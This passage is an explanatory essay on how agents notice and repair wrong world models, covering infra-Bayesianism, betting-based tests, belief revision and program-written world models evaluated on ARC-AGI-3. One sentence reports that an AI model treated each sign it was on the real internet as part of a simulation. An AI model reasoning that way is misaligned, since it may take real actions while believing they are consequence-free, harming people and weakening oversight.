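Suppose the robot gives the catch-all a prior of 5 percent. If the designer assumes that the three possible readings are equally likely on every trip under the catch-all, its probability is close to zero after ten trips. If the designer instead assumes that some unknown model would have predicted each trip with a probability of 1/2, the catch-all ends up with odds of about 1,700 to 1. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of likelihood has determined the result. And even if the catch-all becomes the most probable hypothesis, the robot still doesn't know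 what will happen when it moves.

A catch-all hypothesis with an arbitrary likelihood works as an alarm that goes off when the other hypotheses predict badly enough, and the designer sets the threshold. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in a 2013 article on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, defended checking for such failures openly and outside Bayes' rule. A statistician uses Bayesian updating within a model, then checks whether data simulated from the fitted model look like the real data, and changes the model if they don't. This method doesn't require a probability for the unknown, but someone must choose what to check, and a failed check doesn't supply the next model.

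### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) introduced in 2020, also allows hypotheses that leave some of these probabilities unspecified. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* suggests that an agent that can't learn the whole truth may still learn some property of it. For example, it may learn that every other digit in a stream of zeros and ones is a 0, and leave the other digits open.

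Mathematically, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that have the property. The hypothesis is true if the world stays within the set, even if the world otherwise follows no pattern the agent could describe. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can describe the movement of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities but needs a set to describe the behavior of people.

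The robot in the corridor could have the hypothesis that six moves to the right from the left end always bring it to the right end. This is true of the corridor, although nobody has mentioned a fifth cell. The hypothesis doesn't predict the readings along the way, so the robot doesn't have to invent failed moves to explain them. If the robot charges its battery for six moves before each crossing, it will always arrive, though it will carry a little more charge than it needs.

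The agent plans for the worst case. It calculates each action's average reward under the least favorable distribution in the set, then chooses the action with the highest result. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind. In one test, it chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round in ways the agent can't predict.

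The worst case is 0.3 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second and is sure to average at least 0.4 per round. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior over the two ranges. If the prior is concentrated on a good first lever and a bad second one, the agent pulls the first and may average only 0.3. But a uniform prior also favors the second lever, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, so the example shows only that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't depend on choosing a suitable prior. Oddly, its caution would also keep it on the second lever even if it learned that the first had given higher rewards for a thousand rounds, because its hypothesis allows the first to get worse at any moment.

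### Why not take the average of the set?

If an agent averages its set of distributions and carries on as usual, as a Bayesian might suggest, the average is still a definite claim about the world, and it may be false. When Daniel Filan asked Kosoy about averaging in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy named several problems, beginning with the more technical one that it is unclear how to average in an infinite-dimensional space.

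Gelb illustrates this with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each has a 1/2 probability of the answer being yes. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, chooses which one to ask. A bettor wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no connection with Omega's choice, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one he would get wrong. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet.

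Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, considers a set of possibilities that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet would lose money in the worst case, so she declines and loses nothing. Bob could also have avoided his loss if his prior had included the possibility that Omega was predicting him, but Ingrid didn't have to know how Omega chooses.

Learning from evidence is more complicated for an agent like Ingrid. Suppose the agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it gets 1 for naming the side correctly and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, its best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an average of 0.5. Naming the side correctly guarantees only 0.25.

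Once the coin shows heads, each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Diffractor and Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember, for each possible world, how much it would have received if the coin had shown tails. When the agent includes these amounts, "tails" is again the better answer. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't require the agent to keep track of what didn't happen.

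### The price of planning for the worst

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious. In another test, one lever gives a reward with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In "risky" worlds, an agent that pulls the better lever occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret in the table is the difference between the expected reward of the best strategy for someone who knew the true world and the agent's expected reward.

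| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian agent with a good prior does at least as well as an infra-Bayesian agent, and much better in safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent helps protect against a bad prior, which is worthwhile if a mistake would be very harmful and the designer has little idea how likely it is.

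Infra-Bayesian theory uses a weaker definition of regret for learning over many rounds. Let *V* be the highest average reward an agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true but not what the world would do within it. The regret after *T* rounds is *T* × *V* minus the total reward the agent expects to receive. The agent with the two levers has no regret if it expects 0.4 per round, even if the first lever would have given 0.7.

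Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes this standard stronger. If the agent also has the hypothesis that the first lever always pays with probability at least 0.7, and this is true, then the agent must earn about 0.7 per round to have low regret. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses earns at least roughly the best reward that any true hypothesis guarantees.

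Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper gives a general method for achieving this. The agent forms its predictions through a kind of betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor gains money when its hypothesis is true and the market's predictions keep violating it. Another bettor profits whenever the market's reward predictions are too high, which keeps the agent from becoming overoptimistic. For worlds with a limited number of states and actions, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, compared with the power 2/3 for an earlier method. Over a million episodes, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, leaving other factors aside. Appel and Kosoy did not try to make the method fast enough to run.

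*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a special case in which an agent can do it quickly. The agent chooses a point in a ball, the outcome is a point in another ball, and linear equations limit which average outcomes are possible for each choice. The agent doesn't know these equations, so it keeps a rough estimate of which outcomes can occur. It repeats the choice with the best worst case under this estimate, and enlarges the estimate if the average outcome falls clearly outside it. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound that grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to the square root, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

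Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions), make the problem NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm solves it in general. In most of the hard cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, but Kosoy and Pathak also give one in which planning is easy and only learning is hard. Some classes of hypotheses can't be learned well even with unlimited computing time. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers a learner that may give several answers at once. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes over *N* rounds is constant, proportional to the square root of *N*, or proportional to *N*, up to logarithmic factors.

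The agent by Aryal and colleagues falls far short of these results. It handles only small problems without changing states, and its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but still needs a version of it, because at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses must be true and informative enough to be useful. The hypothesis that anything can happen, for example, is always true but guarantees nothing. If all the robot's partial hypotheses include the claim that three successful moves always cross the corridor, they are all false, and the robot is no better off than with its original prior.

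## How can an agent tell that its model is wrong, and not just unlucky or out of date?

An agent whose hypotheses are all false in the same way can't find this out by comparing them with one another. It has to notice that its observations fit none of them. But a surprising observation doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. When the robot in the corridor makes three moves from the left end and reads "neither", the reading has five possible causes.

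| Cause | In the corridor | What else the robot should then find |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model is right, and a move happened to fail | Later trips vary as the model predicts |
| Faulty sensor | The sensor missed the right end | Another way of measuring position disagrees with the sensor |
| Changed world | Builders lengthened the corridor last night | Trips in the log often took three moves until yesterday |
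| Wrong parameter | Moves fail more often than the robot thought | Some other failure rate fits all the trips |
| Wrong structure | The corridor has always had a fifth cell | No failure rate fits the trips |

Each cause calls for a different response. The robot should ignore bad luck, report a broken sensor, update its map after building work, and correct a failure rate by Bayesian updating. It needs to replace its model only if there was always a fifth cell, because then the model was wrong from the start.

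### Would the model produce data like these?

In a four-cell corridor, the readings from one of the robot's trips are most probable when the failure rate *s* is 1/4, which gives them a probability of 27/128, or about 0.21. Ten such trips in a row therefore have a probability of at most about 1.7 in ten million, whatever the failure rate.

A record's low probability under a model isn't enough to refute the model, because any long record is improbable in all its detail. If someone tosses a fair coin 23 times, the exact sequence that comes up had a probability of about 1 in 8 million, and nobody concludes that the coin is unfair. A record counts against the model if the model would usually produce a different kind of record.

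An agent can test its model with a predictive check, the comparison of real and simulated data that Gelman and Shalizi recommended. The agent picks a summary of the data and counts how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data. With *s* = 0.25, the simulated robot crosses a four-cell corridor in three moves on 42% of trips, in four on 32%, and in five or more on 26%. The real robot took exactly four moves on all ten trips. Ten simulated trips all take the same number of moves only about once in 5,300 sets. The robot isn't certain that *s* is 0.25, but if the simulation draws *s* from the robot's posterior after ten trips, the figure rises to about once in 800, so chance is still a poor explanation.

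The result depends on which summary the robot checks. With *s* = 0.25, the model predicts an average of four moves per trip, which is also the real average. A robot that checked only the average would find a perfect fit, because it had adjusted *s* to produce one. It should check a summary that fitting *s* doesn't automatically match, such as how much the trips vary.

### Betting against the model

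Ordinary significance tests become misleading if a robot checks its model after every trip. A 5% test rejects a correct model one time in 20 if the robot runs it once, after a number of trips fixed beforehand. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, so a robot that keeps testing after every trip will almost certainly reject a correct model eventually.

The robot can avoid this by betting against its model. Suppose one part of its program plays a skeptic, who starts with 1 unit of money. After the first trip, the skeptic bets everything that the next trip will give the same readings again. A four-cell model gives this a probability of at most 27/128, so the robot pays 128/27, or about 4.74, times the stake if the skeptic wins. The bet is fair if *s* is 1/4, and the skeptic loses on average for any other value. *Betting on Bets* (2026) gives the general condition for such tests,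 which is that the skeptic's expected wealth must never rise under any distribution that the model allows.

In the actual corridor, the skeptic has 4.74 units after the second trip and 22.5 after the third. If the skeptic keeps betting, the total after ten trips is about 1.2 million.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this wealth into a test. If the model is correct, the probability that the skeptic's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the probability were higher, a skeptic who stopped on reaching 20 would end with more than 1 unit on average, but nobody can raise their average wealth with bets that are fair or worse. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. Because the bound covers the whole series of bets, the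 test stays valid even if the robot checks the wealth after each trip.

The robot can therefore reject its model two trips after the trip that suggested the bet. It doesn't need a five-cell model to do this, because the skeptic only has to name a pattern, "the same readings again", without explaining it.

The risk of a false alarm is a little lower than 1/20. It is at most 4.4% in a four-cell corridor, because the skeptic reaches 20 only by winning both of the first two bets. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces Ville's inequality with an exact equation. An agent that can calculate the equation's terms may be able to use a threshold below 20 and detect a wrong model sooner. It can lower the threshold further if it decides in advance which trip will be the last, but it may lose the guarantee if it keeps testing after that trip.

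A skeptic who bets all the money each time loses it after one trip with different readings and can't raise an alarm after that, however strange the later trips are. Betting only half each time multiplies the money by 2.87 when the pattern repeats and halves it when it doesn't. The skeptic then needs three repetitions instead of two to pass 20, but can still raise an alarm after an occasional exception.

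The skeptic also has to choose a bet before seeing the trips it covers. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports a theorem by Ville about fully specified models. Whenever such a model gives an event a probability below 1/1,000, some betting strategy multiplies the skeptic's money by more than 1,000 if the event happens. So some bet would always expose a surprising pattern, but the agent may not think of it in time.

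One remedy is to divide the money among many skeptics with different bets. If there are 100 of them and only one has the right idea, that one must multiply its share by 2,000 to bring the total to 20. Its share grows by a factor of 4.74 per trip, so this takes five trips. Watching for the 99 other patterns adds only three trips.

The robot can also start a bet partway through its working life, because Ville's inequality has a conditional version that applies from any given moment on (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024). But a robot that starts a new bet with 1 unit every week runs a new risk of a false alarm, of up to 1/20, each time.

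Two bets can separate a wrong parameter from a wrong structure. Suppose the robot had believed that *s* was 0.05. A trip of more than three moves then has a probability of about 0.14, so one skeptic can bet on such trips at a payout of seven times the stake. If the true rate in a four-cell corridor is 0.25, this skeptic will get rich by betting a modest share each time. A second skeptic, who has to accept odds that are fair or worse for every value of *s*, will not. If both skeptics get rich, adjusting *s* won't help.

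### A changed world or a mistaken belief?

If the second skeptic gets rich, some part of the robot's model was wrong about the corridor during those trips, though it may have been right earlier. The robot has to know whether that part was always wrong or became wrong, because revision and update lead to different conclusions from the same new fact.

The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon worked out a logic of update in the early 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how update differs from revision with the example of an agent who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells her that a book has since been put there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

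In the second case, the agent starts with two possible worlds, one with only the book on the table and one with only the magazine. She updates each world separately, an idea that the survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) credits to the computer scientist Marianne Winslett. She changes each world as little as she can to make the news true. The first already has a book on the table, so it stays the same. The second gains a book and keeps its magazine. In revision, the agent instead asks which of her original worlds fit the news, and only the first does.

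The choice between revising and updating affects how the robot interprets its earlier trips. Suppose that after ten trips someone tells it that the corridor has five cells. If it revises, it concludes that the corridor always had five cells, so none of its 40 moves failed. If it updates, it still believes that the corridor had four cells during those trips and that ten of the 40 moves failed. It will then expect about one move in four to fail in the longer corridor too, and will plan for more than five moves per crossing when four are enough.

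Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, show that update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense always explains an observation by a recent change. This makes it poorly suited to an agent that may have been wrong from the beginning. Update also can't help an agent whose beliefs already contradict one another. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Alternative Operations of Change*, quote Katsuno and Mendelzon's explanation that if no possible world fits the agent's description, there is no world for the change to start from.

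Friedman and Halpern also think it misleading to say that revision is for static worlds and update for changing ones. Revision requires the truth of the sentences to stay fixed, but the world itself can change. Moving a block can make "the block is on the table" false, but it doesn't affect the truth of "the block is on the table at time 0". If an agent puts a time in every sentence, most of the difference between the two operations disappears. The robot can then store "the corridor had four cells on Monday" and "the corridor has four cells on Tuesday" as separate beliefs and check which the evidence contradicts.

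The evidence may not show whether a model was wrong from the start or has gone out of date. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who believes that Tweety, a bird, has a broken wing, and then learns that Tweety can fly. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken, and the new fact fits both explanations.

An agent can often tell whether its model is wrong or just out of date from how it received new information. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives the example of an agent that believes the lights in two rooms are either both on or both off. If a photograph shows that the light in room B is on, and the agent is sure that nobody has gone in, it should conclude that the light in room A is also on. If it instead watches a robot enter room B and knows that movement switches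 on the light there, it has learned nothing about room A.

*A Stochastic Belief Management Architecture for Agent Control* (Rens, Meyer and Moodley) describes an agent that labels each observation as the result of a physical event or as pure information, such as an announcement, and uses the label to choose how to change its beliefs. A reading of "neither" in a corridor comes with no such label, so the robot would have to check its log for signs of a change. There is no sign of one if its trips have given the same readings since the first day, though a log that starts today can't show whether the corridor grew yesterday.

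### How an agent can conclude that it was wrong

Once an agent has decided that it was mistaken, it has to record the mistake as well as correct the belief. Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, describe an agent that does. (This is Steven Shapiro, not the author of the paper on truth maintenance systems.)

The situation calculus is a logical language for reasoning about actions. A situation is a starting state plus every action since then, so two situations can differ in their past even if the world looks the same in both. The agent ranks the situations it considers possible by plausibility, with 0 for the most plausible, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When it acts, it adds the action to each situation. When it uses a sensor, it drops every situation in which the sensor would have given a different result.

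In Shapiro and colleagues' example, an agent can be in either of two rooms, each with a light. It is actually in room 2, and both lights are on. But it ranks the situations as follows:

- Rank 0: It is in room 1, where the light is off.
- Rank 1: It is in room 1, where the light is on.
- Rank 2: It is in room 2, where the light is on, and the light in room 1 may be on or off.

It then takes four actions.

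| Action | Sensor result | What the agent believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Senses the light where it is | On | It is in room 1, and the light there is on |
| Senses whether it is in room 1 | No | It is in room 2 and was wrong about being in room 1; it has no opinion about the light in room 1 |
| Goes to the other room | None | It is in room 1 |
| Senses the light where it is | On | The light in room 1 is on |

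After the second action, only situations of rank 2 are left. In each of them, the agent was already in room 2 before it used the sensor. The agent also remembers what it believed then, so it concludes that its earlier belief was false. Shapiro and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the agent's action can't have changed the fact in question. The third action, going to the other room, does change where the agent is, so afterwards the agent believes that it was right to think it was in room 2 before. The agent reaches both conclusions without being told whether to revise or update.

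The first action shows how an agent can revise the wrong belief. The sensor correctly reported a light in room 2, but the agent took it to be the light in room 1. The agent gave up a belief about the room 1 light, when its mistake was about its own location.

This agent also trusts its sensors completely. It never reconsiders a situation it has dropped, so two conflicting readings of an unchanged fact can leave it with no situations at all, and it then believes everything. Jin and Thielscher criticize this in *Representing Beliefs in the Fluent Calculus*. In their version, the agent keeps the states that conflict with a reading but makes them less plausible, by an amount that depends on how reliable the reading is.

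Delgrande and Levesque, in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, also keep every situation and change only the ranks, but they allow an action to go wrong without the agent noticing. For example, an agent tries to paint an object red, but nothing happens. It believes the object is red, while keeping a less plausible history in which the painting failed. When its sensor shows that the object isn't red, that history becomes the most plausible one, and the agent concludes that its action failed.

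How readily such an agent blames its actions depends on how it ranks failures. Suppose the robot ranks four-cell corridors at 0 and a five-cell corridor at 5. In the version that Delgrande and Levesque prefer, any history with a new failure ranks behind every history the agent was already considering. A five-cell corridor without failures therefore ranks ahead of a four-cell corridor with one, and the robot believes in a fifth cell after the first unexpected "neither".

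They also mention a gentler version in which each failure counts for only one rank. The four-cell corridor then drops one rank relative to the five-cell corridor with every crossing. The two corridors are level after five crossings, and on the sixth the robot starts to believe there is a fifth cell. This is closer to what a sensible person would do, but it works only if the robot's initial ranking included a five-cell corridor.

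In both versions, the agent always believes the latest sensor reading. Delgrande and Levesque suggest that a designer could allow for noisy sensors by changing how much each reading affects the ranks, but they only sketch this.

A single event can show an agent both that the world has changed and that its model was already wrong. Schwering, Lakemeyer and Pagnucco (2017) describe a robot that drops a box it believes to be empty and then hears a clink. Something has just broken, so the world has changed, but the robot also has to conclude that the box was never empty.

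### Which part of the model is to blame?

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict a result, a physicist also has to assume, among other things, that the instruments work and that nothing has disturbed them. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to everything a person believes about the world, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

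The skeptic's winnings have the same limitation. They are evidence against the combination of claims that the corridor has four cells, that moves fail at random and equally often everywhere, and that the sensor works. De Kleer's system would record this combination as a nogood. To narrow down which claim is false, the robot needs an experiment whose result depends on only some of them.

The simplest test is to move back and forth between the left end and the next cell, where the robot can see directly whether each move worked and the corridor's length makes no difference. If a quarter of all moves fail, the probability that 20 in a row succeed is about 0.3%. Twenty successes would therefore be strong evidence against general wheel trouble, but they wouldn't show whether the model has the corridor's length right.

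The robot could still blame the sensor, which might detect the right end only when the robot bumps into the wall. In a four-cell corridor, the robot would then reach the end on its third move without detecting it, and bump into the wall on its fourth. Or the robot could blame a ridge in the floor that always stops its first attempt to leave the third cell. Two more tests check these explanations.

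| Explanation | 20 moves between the first two cells | Moves needed to return from the right end | Last reading after two moves right and two left, from the left end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells, a quarter of moves fail at random | About five failures | Three or more, varying | "Left end" 73% of the time |
| Four cells, sensor needs a bump at the right end | No failures | Three | "Left end" |
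| Four cells, ridge in the third cell | No failures | Four | "Neither" |
| Five cells, no failures | No failures | Four | "Left end" |

In the actual corridor, the robot would get the results in the last row. No single test separates all four explanations, but the three together do.

Someone determined to keep the four-cell model could still claim that the ridge stops the robot only when it keeps moving in the direction it was going when it entered the cell. This fits all three tests, but it predicts that after three moves to the right, the robot needs only two to get back to the left end. It would actually need three. They could then claim that the third cell has two separate positions and that the robot has to pass through both. This would fit everything, but a cell with two positions is just two cells under one name, so the revised model has the same structure as the new one.

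Friedman and Halpern describe a similar search for faulty components in an electronic circuit, a task de Kleer's system was partly developed for. The agent can't be certain that a circuit has no faults even if it passes every test, because a fault might appear only with inputs the agent hasn't tried. The method also assumes that faults don't come and go. If the robot's sensor worked only on some days, the robot could wrongly blame the floor after comparing Monday's test with Tuesday's.

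### How much evidence should it take?

An agent can err by revising a good model because of noise, or by explaining away every anomaly and keeping a bad model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made the second mistake when it treated each sign that it was on the real internet as part of a realistic simulation.

Explaining an anomaly away isn't always wrong, though. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was affecting its orbit, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

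The two explanations looked equally good at first, but each led to its own prediction, which astronomers could check with a telescope. An agent should test its own excuses in the same way. If the robot blames failed moves, it should expect them near the left end too, and record how often it has used this excuse without finding any there.

How long an agent should keep excusing its model's failures depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a robot can test the corridor in ten minutes, but would lose five hours if it ran out of power halfway. Testing is worthwhile as soon as the odds that the model is wrong exceed 10 to 300, or 1 to 30. Replacing a correct map would waste more time, say 20 hours, because other robots use it too. If keeping a wrong map would still waste five hours, the robot should wait to replace it until the odds that it is wrong exceed 4 to 1.

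Suppose that after the first trip, the robot gives odds of 1 to 100 that something unknown makes every trip the same. Each repetition multiplies these odds by at least 4.74. One repetition is enough to justify the tests, and four are enough to justify a new map, if the robot has one. If the robot used a single threshold for both decisions, it would either test too late or replace the map too soon.

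While the robot is still unsure, it can also limit the harm from being wrong by charging its battery enough for six moves, as an infra-Bayesian robot would. Six moves would be enough about 96% of the time, even if the corridor had four cells and a quarter of the robot's moves really did fail.

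## Where does a replacement model come from, and how is it compared with the old one?

The tests in the corridor can show the robot that its four-cell model is wrong, but they don't give it a five-cell model to use instead. The robot needs a way to generate candidate models and a way to judge them. A generator that produces a hundred bad models for every good one is still useful if the robot judges strictly, but the robot can't choose the right model unless the generator produces it.

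Theories of probability mostly concern how to judge models that have already been proposed. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, repeat a remark by statisticians that calculating within a model is routine, while constructing one takes thought. They deal with the calculation and assume that new hypotheses come from outside the theory.

### Changing a model's structure

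One of the simplest structural changes is to split a state in two. Suppose the robot files every move under the cell it believes it is in. When its third move gives "neither", it concludes that it failed to leave the third cell. After ten crossings, its record for "move right from the third cell" contains ten cases of "neither" and ten of "right end". In a world without chance, the same action in the same state always has the same result. A mixed record then means that the robot has filed two different situations under one name. It can separate them as follows:

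1. It finds that a move to the right gives "neither" if it has just come from the second cell, and "right end" if it has already tried once to leave the third.
2. It splits the third cell. Cell 3a is where it is when it arrives from the left, and cell 3b is where it is after one more move to the right.
3. It fills in the moves. A move right leads from 3a to 3b, and from 3b to the right end. Its records of return trips supply the moves to the left.
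4. It renames 3b the fourth cell and the right end the fifth.

The new model has five cells and no failed moves. The split also adds a value to the robot's position variable, which the robot could never do by withdrawing beliefs.

But if the wheels really do slip at random, every cell will have a mixed record. The robot could then keep finding accidental differences, such as more failed moves on even-numbered trips, and keep inventing cells to match, so a candidate produced by splitting still needs to be justified.

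An agent can also add a hidden variable, an unobserved quantity that affects what it observes. The woman who discovered that her bus was an on-demand minibus needed a hidden variable for the number of bookings. Or the agent can invent a predicate, a new property or relation to use in its rules, as ABC did to distinguish birth mothers from stepmothers.

### Writing the model as a program

If the world model is a computer program, all these changes are edits to its text. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described an agent that learned video games this way, and called the approach theory-based reinforcement learning. The agent modeled each game as a short program that stated what kinds of objects there were and what happened when they collided. It used Bayesian inference to choose between programs and planned by running them. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did,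 but the researchers had given it the language it wrote the programs in.

WorldCoder, from 2024, has a language model write the world model in Python. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with most such agents, which use the language model itself to simulate the world. The agent can then plan by running the code, without calling the language model again. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect, replay and verify such code independently of the model that wrote it. The code also gives the agent an explicit set of beliefs that it can edit one at a time, which its weights do not provide.

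WorldCoder looks for one large program that describes the whole environment, and *PoE-World* (2025) argues that this search becomes too hard beyond simple grid worlds. The PoE-World system instead combines many small programs, each of which gives probabilities for some part of what happens next. It multiplies these probabilities, so it can also model chance. From a brief demonstration, it built a model of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that was accurate enough for planning.

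Working out what the objects are is the harder problem for an agent that has to change its ontology. WorldCoder needs someone to supply them. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends WorldCoder to work without this help and tests the new system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The agent sees a grid of colored squares and a list of allowed actions, but it isn't told the rules, the goal or which squares belong together.

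OPINE-World repeats four steps:

1. It stores each grid, the action it took and the reward in a log. A program called the extractor then turns the grids into objects with types and properties. The agent can rewrite the extractor.
2. It counts what each action has done to each type of object in each context, and treats mixed results as a sign of a missing distinction. It also keeps notes in ordinary language on ideas that are still too vague to program.
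3. A language model writes programs that predict the next state and the reward. The system checks them against the whole log, and the language model uses every wrong prediction to revise them.
4. The agent plans with the programs. If a prediction fails, it stops and collects related cases. If it can't find a plan that leads to a reward, it tests whatever it understands least.

To decide what to test, OPINE-World gives each record a score of 1 − *m*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of observations and *m* is the number of times the most common result occurred. The robot's mixed record for the third cell would score 1 − 10/21, or about 0.52. After the split, each half would score about 0.09. An action the robot has never tried scores 1.

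ARC-AGI-3 scores are based on how many actions an agent takes compared with a baseline set by first-time human players. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%.

Without the counts in the second step, Opus 4.8 scored 58.2% and completed 12 games instead of 20. Courtis and colleagues looked at nine games in which the two versions reached different levels. The full version discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced version 449, but both correctly modeled more than 96% of what they had discovered. The reduced version also repeated 14.4% of its action sequences, compared with 6.0% for the full version. It could usually explain the effects it found but found too few, so an agent in this position needs better experiments more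 than it needs new hypotheses.

OPINE-World also did better than WorldCoder on most of WorldCoder's own test worlds when both used the same weak model, GPT-6 Luna. In one world with a locked door, WorldCoder's first attempt took 2.45 times as many actions as necessary, compared with 1.06 times for OPINE-World. But WorldCoder mastered a puzzle with two boxes in fewer attempts, about 12 compared with 17.

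In another experiment, Courtis and colleagues required the language model to put every rule under a single type of object or a relation between types. These programs predicted unseen events worst, because many rules don't belong to any one object when objects strongly affect one another. The language model also sometimes settled on the wrong types early, and repairing those programs took a lot of work. It seems better for an agent to keep a tentative ontology in its notes until it has enough evidence to build a program around it.

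### How well can people and AI systems work out an unfamiliar world?

In 2025, people were still substantially better at this than AI systems. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 517 people and five leading models on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Participants first explored a world without a goal and could reset it as often as they liked. Then they had to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or plan a way to reach a target. Warrier and colleagues attribute people's better performance to differences in exploration and belief updating.

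The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed within six months. The table shows results on games that ARC Prize has not made fully public.

| System, 2026 | What it keeps from earlier steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March | Notes | 0.51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Notes | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned the games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the state. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, again with a setup that preserves earlier reasoning.

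Memory made a large difference for older models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when it retained its reasoning and could condense long histories. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) has a smaller open model record confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files. The model scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card without internet access.

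AI systems can produce good models of small worlds they have never seen. The worlds of ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and change only when the agent acts, so one wrong prediction refutes a model. A robot whose wheels slip can't reject a model after one wrong prediction, so it has to weigh the candidate models by their probabilities.

### How much probability should a new model get?

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when an agent discovers a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should keep their ratios. Suppose an agent gives one model a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, then discovers a third and decides to give it 0.2. It multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.48 and 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2. Bayesian updating also keeps the ratios between the remaining possibilities when it eliminates others. Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't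 determine how much probability the new model should get.

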